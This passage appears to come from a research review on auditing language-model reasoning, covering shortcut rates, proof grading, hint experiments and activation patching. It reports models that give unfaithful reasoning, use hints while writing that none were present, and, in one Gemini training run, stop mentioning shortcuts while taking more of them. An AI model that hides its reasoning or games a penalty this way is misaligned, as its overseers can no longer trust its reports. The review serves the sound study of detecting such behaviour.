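Larger models have the same problem, though Advani's percentages do not apply to them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They call a correct answer "hacked" if, at an essential step, the model uses a shortcut such as guessing or a numerical search instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. The share of correct answers that were hacked ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model. Shortcuts were far more common on harder problems.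 They appeared in 2.2% of all solutions to easy textbook problems, compared with 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

A hacked answer can still have a valid justification. One problem is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. The "hack" label is more useful for measuring a model's skill in number theory than for judging whether its answer had a good reason behind it.

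The rates also depend on an imperfect detector, a vote among up to three language models. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and the detector missed 39% of those they called hacked and flagged 17% of those they called clean. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but with these error rates the detector would overcount whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked, so the low figures for the best models could be too high. The experts' sample deliberately included extra flagged solutions, which may have distorted the error rates, and the 2.2% rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rare there.

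Ren and colleagues also tried forbidding the shortcuts and letting the models say they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instruction, three models' accuracy on hard problems fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and they declined to answer 22.5% of the time. The share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so more than half of the lost accuracy came from answers that the detector counted as using shortcuts.

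### Grading whole proofs

A mathematical proof has clearer standards than most written reasoning, so experts can judge its validity more reliably. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience of olympiad mathematics graded 5,062 proofs written by six models. One part of the project used problems with a final answer, and the judges checked a proof only if its answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the right answer about equally often, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

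Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, each judge is wrong about 5% of the time, which is far too rare to explain the result for o3. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those 114 came from o3.

Models have improved quickly since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 97% on AIME and HMMT, two contests scored by final answer, and that the best models also do well in difficult contests that require proofs. But models still often "prove" false statements. If a model writes its proof in Lean, a computer can rule out invalid steps, though the statement it proves may still be vacuous. For proofs in ordinary language, someone still has to grade the argument.

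That grader is often another language model, which polished writing can mislead. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader without reference material overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a 0–7 scale. It gave one proof of a Putnam competition problem all 7 points, while a grader with reference material found a fatal flaw and gave it 1. In the 20 cases where the two graders disagreed most, 80% of the proofs were polished but contained basic logical errors. Automatic grading can also be too harsh. One grader gave near-zero scores to solutions that began with a failed attempt and then restarted with a correct proof.

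### Whether models notice a wrong justification

To audit reasoning, language models have to notice when a correct answer has a bad justification. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this by taking correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaging the reasoning while keeping the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step or substituted a circular argument. Nine models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

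Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. Each also gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the undamaged solutions, so they were not simply harsh or careless graders. But their success rates on the damaged solutions ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. In a separate test on easier problems, 195 people solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the damaged solutions.

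In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The circular solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and states that the number must be 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. It credited the student with setting the trucks plus twice the trucks equal to 60 and solving to get 20, which the student never did.

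All the models also did poorly on solutions with a deleted step, even though they had been told to treat a missing step as a flaw. This failure is easier to excuse, because a reader can often fill in the step, and people did little better than chance on the same solutions.

Models can also fail to recognise flaws they were just asked to write. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models write a correct answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, then showed each model its own text and asked whether the answer was right but the reasoning wrong. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.58, equivalent to saying yes about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and GPT-5 scored −0.05. When the explanation was supposed to be incomplete instead of wrong, the average was −0.08. A low score could also mean that the model had failed to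 write a flawed explanation, but an audit found that few outputs broke the instructions.

### Checking Euclid sentence by sentence

Translating an informal argument into Lean would let a computer check it, but only if the translation follows the argument. Lean accepts any valid proof of a theorem, including one that has nothing in common with the original argument.

Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, illustrate this with a proposition from Euclid's *Elements*, which states that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, then the sides AB and AC are equal. Euclid argues by contradiction:

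1. Suppose that the sides are unequal, and let AB be the longer.
2. Mark a point D on AB so that DB is as long as AC.
3. Triangles DBC and ACB then have two equal sides and an equal angle between them, so by an earlier proposition the triangles are equal.
4. But DBC is only a part of ACB, which is absurd. The sides are therefore equal.

A much shorter Lean proof flips the triangle over and places it on top of itself. That proof is valid, but it would be valid even if Euclid's own argument were nonsense.

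Mao and colleagues therefore set five conditions for a faithful translation, in addition to Lean's acceptance of the proof:

- The sentences that the translator works from make up the whole original proof, in order.
- Each sentence makes a single claim.
- The Lean version of each claim and assumption means the same as the original.
- The claims appear in the Lean proof in the same order.
- Any earlier proposition that a sentence cites appears before the claim it supports.

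They used AI agents to translate the first three books of the *Elements* in this way and found at least 52 gaps and mistakes. In one case, the English edition justifies cutting a line in half by citing a proposition about cutting an angle in half. They also tested a proof in which a language model had stated that a certain angle was a right angle, and Lean proved that it was not.

A computer can check the order of the claims and the citations, but a person or a language model has to judge whether each claim means the same in Lean as in the original. Mao and colleagues call their conditions necessary but not sufficient, since a formal proof has to fill gaps that the original leaves open. Even a perfect translation would show only that the written argument is valid, and a model could guess an answer and then write a valid argument for it.

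### Adding a hint

To find out whether the answer depended on something the text leaves out, researchers add a hint to the question. A typical experiment works like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and chooses B.
2. The researchers ask again, adding a remark that an expert thinks the answer is C.
3. If the model now chooses C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the expert.

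Suppose the model switches to C and gives other reasons for it. If it reliably chooses B without the remark and C with it, the remark caused the switch, and the written reasoning left the remark out.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that when a feature of the prompt biased models' answers, the models invented justifications that did not acknowledge the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when models trained to reason at length relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models even wrote that they saw no hint in the question while using it.

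Other tests had better results. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more open about hints than models without reasoning training, although the experiment used only hints about what the user believed. More recent work suggests that no single percentage will describe how open models are. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's private reasoning and the answer it shows the user can differ in what they reveal. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) finds that the result depends on where the hint appears and how the researchers present it.

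Written reasoning can still contribute to a model's answer even if it leaves out a hint that influenced the model. The expert's opinion might lead a model to try to derive C, and the model might choose C only because the derivation seems to work. The hint experiment would correctly show an omission, but the derivation would still be part of the reason for the answer.

### Cutting short or corrupting the text

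Researchers can also change the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the text short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, the answer did not depend on that half. If an inserted mistake changes the answer in the way we would expect from that mistake, the answer depended on that step.

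An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. A model might correct an inserted mistake, which requires reading the text. A model that has lost half its reasoning might work out the rest without writing it down. This is the problem of preemption again, because the original answer could have depended on the text even though the model had another way to reach it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* therefore separates two properties. Cutting the text short tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether wrong text constrains what the model writes next.

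The paper, from September 2026, inserts errors into the written reasoning and finds that the reasoning's effect on the answer ranges from almost none to substantial, depending on how difficult the task is. This fits how the models work, since a model can calculate an easy answer internally but has to use its own text to store the intermediate results of a long calculation.

The effect of difficulty also limits what we can conclude from the hint experiments. A model can copy "the answer is C" without any reasoning, so it has no need to write about the hint. If the hint were a coded message that took twenty steps to decipher, the model would probably have to decipher it in writing, where an auditor could see it. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative despite the evidence that it is often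 unfaithful. The results on hard tasks are more relevant to an auditor worried about complicated misbehaviour. However, a model that has to write out a calculation could still leave out why it chose that calculation.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run with a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could avoid it either by not taking a shortcut or by not mentioning one.

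Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who counted only the open mentions would have seen a large improvement and missed this rise. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor therefore also needs to know how a model was trained before taking reasoning that mentions no shortcuts as a good sign.

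### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activations are the numbers it calculates between reading its input and producing its output. Changing them lets researchers test what an answer depends on without trusting the model's description. The usual method is activation patching, which Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, explain with a logic puzzle:

1. The model reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and should continue with "C". The researchers save its activations.
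2. The model reads a version in which the second sentence is "All Q are C", so the conclusion no longer follows.
3. The researchers run the second version again, but replace the activations of one component with those saved from the first.
4. If this moves the output strongly towards "C", the component plays a part in producing that answer.

Repeating this for every component gives a map of the parts that matter, called a circuit. The circuit may implement a poor reason. Chan and colleagues discuss a known circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary" by finding the names, suppressing the one that appears twice and producing the one that remains. The same rule would solve the logic puzzle correctly, suppressing A and B and producing C. But it would also produce C after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where that conclusion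 does not follow.

Sun and colleagues used patching to show that models' explanations of their grades differed from what determined the grades. They took damaged solutions that a model had accepted as valid and made copies in which the final answer was too high by one. They saved the model's activations at the wrong answer and inserted them while the model read the original solution. The steps stayed the same, so a model that was judging the steps should have given the same verdict.

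| Model | Verdicts that changed after patching all layers | Verdicts that changed after rewriting the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.6% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.6% | 87.3% |

The models' original evaluations missed the flawed steps or gave spurious justifications for them. After the patching, the models rejected the same steps far more often. Their original explanations presented the verdict as a judgement of the reasoning, but in most of these cases the verdict depended on whether the final answer was right.

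Rewriting the answer changed the verdict about as often as patching did, so an ordinary perturbation test would have revealed the same dependence. Patching also shows that the influence passes through the activations at the answer. No single layer carries all of this influence, because patching only the most promising layer changed between 14.2% and 47.2% of the verdicts. The answer is also not the only cause, since many verdicts stayed the same.

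Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. Sun and colleagues trained one to tell valid from invalid reasoning in GPT-oss-20B. It was about 89% accurate when the model's own verdict was right, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions the model had wrongly accepted, which are the cases where an auditor would most need it.

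A probe can also find information that the model does not use, just as an agent can have a proof available without basing its decision on it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on a puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target (for example, 10 × 50 − 75 = 425). Towards the end of the model's reasoning, probes predicted well whether its answer would be correct (a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But when the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with correct answers, the model did not reliably improve. In their main comparison, no setting corrected more than 5 of 256 answers, and the settings that corrected 5 also made 3 or 4 correct answers wrong.

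These methods cover only a small part of what models do. Patching tests one contrast that the researchers have chosen, such as a right answer against a wrong one, and does not detect influences they did not think to vary. Sun and colleagues could patch only models whose internal numbers are public, so their results on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 come from behaviour and written summaries alone. Chan and colleagues add that most studies of reasoning circuits use models trained only to predict text, and that the findings may not hold for models trained to follow instructions. Computation is also a limit, because the number of tests multiplies with the length of the reasoning and the number of components. Nwadike and colleagues chose a model with 3 million parameters because thorough probing and intervention can require too much computation at a few billion.
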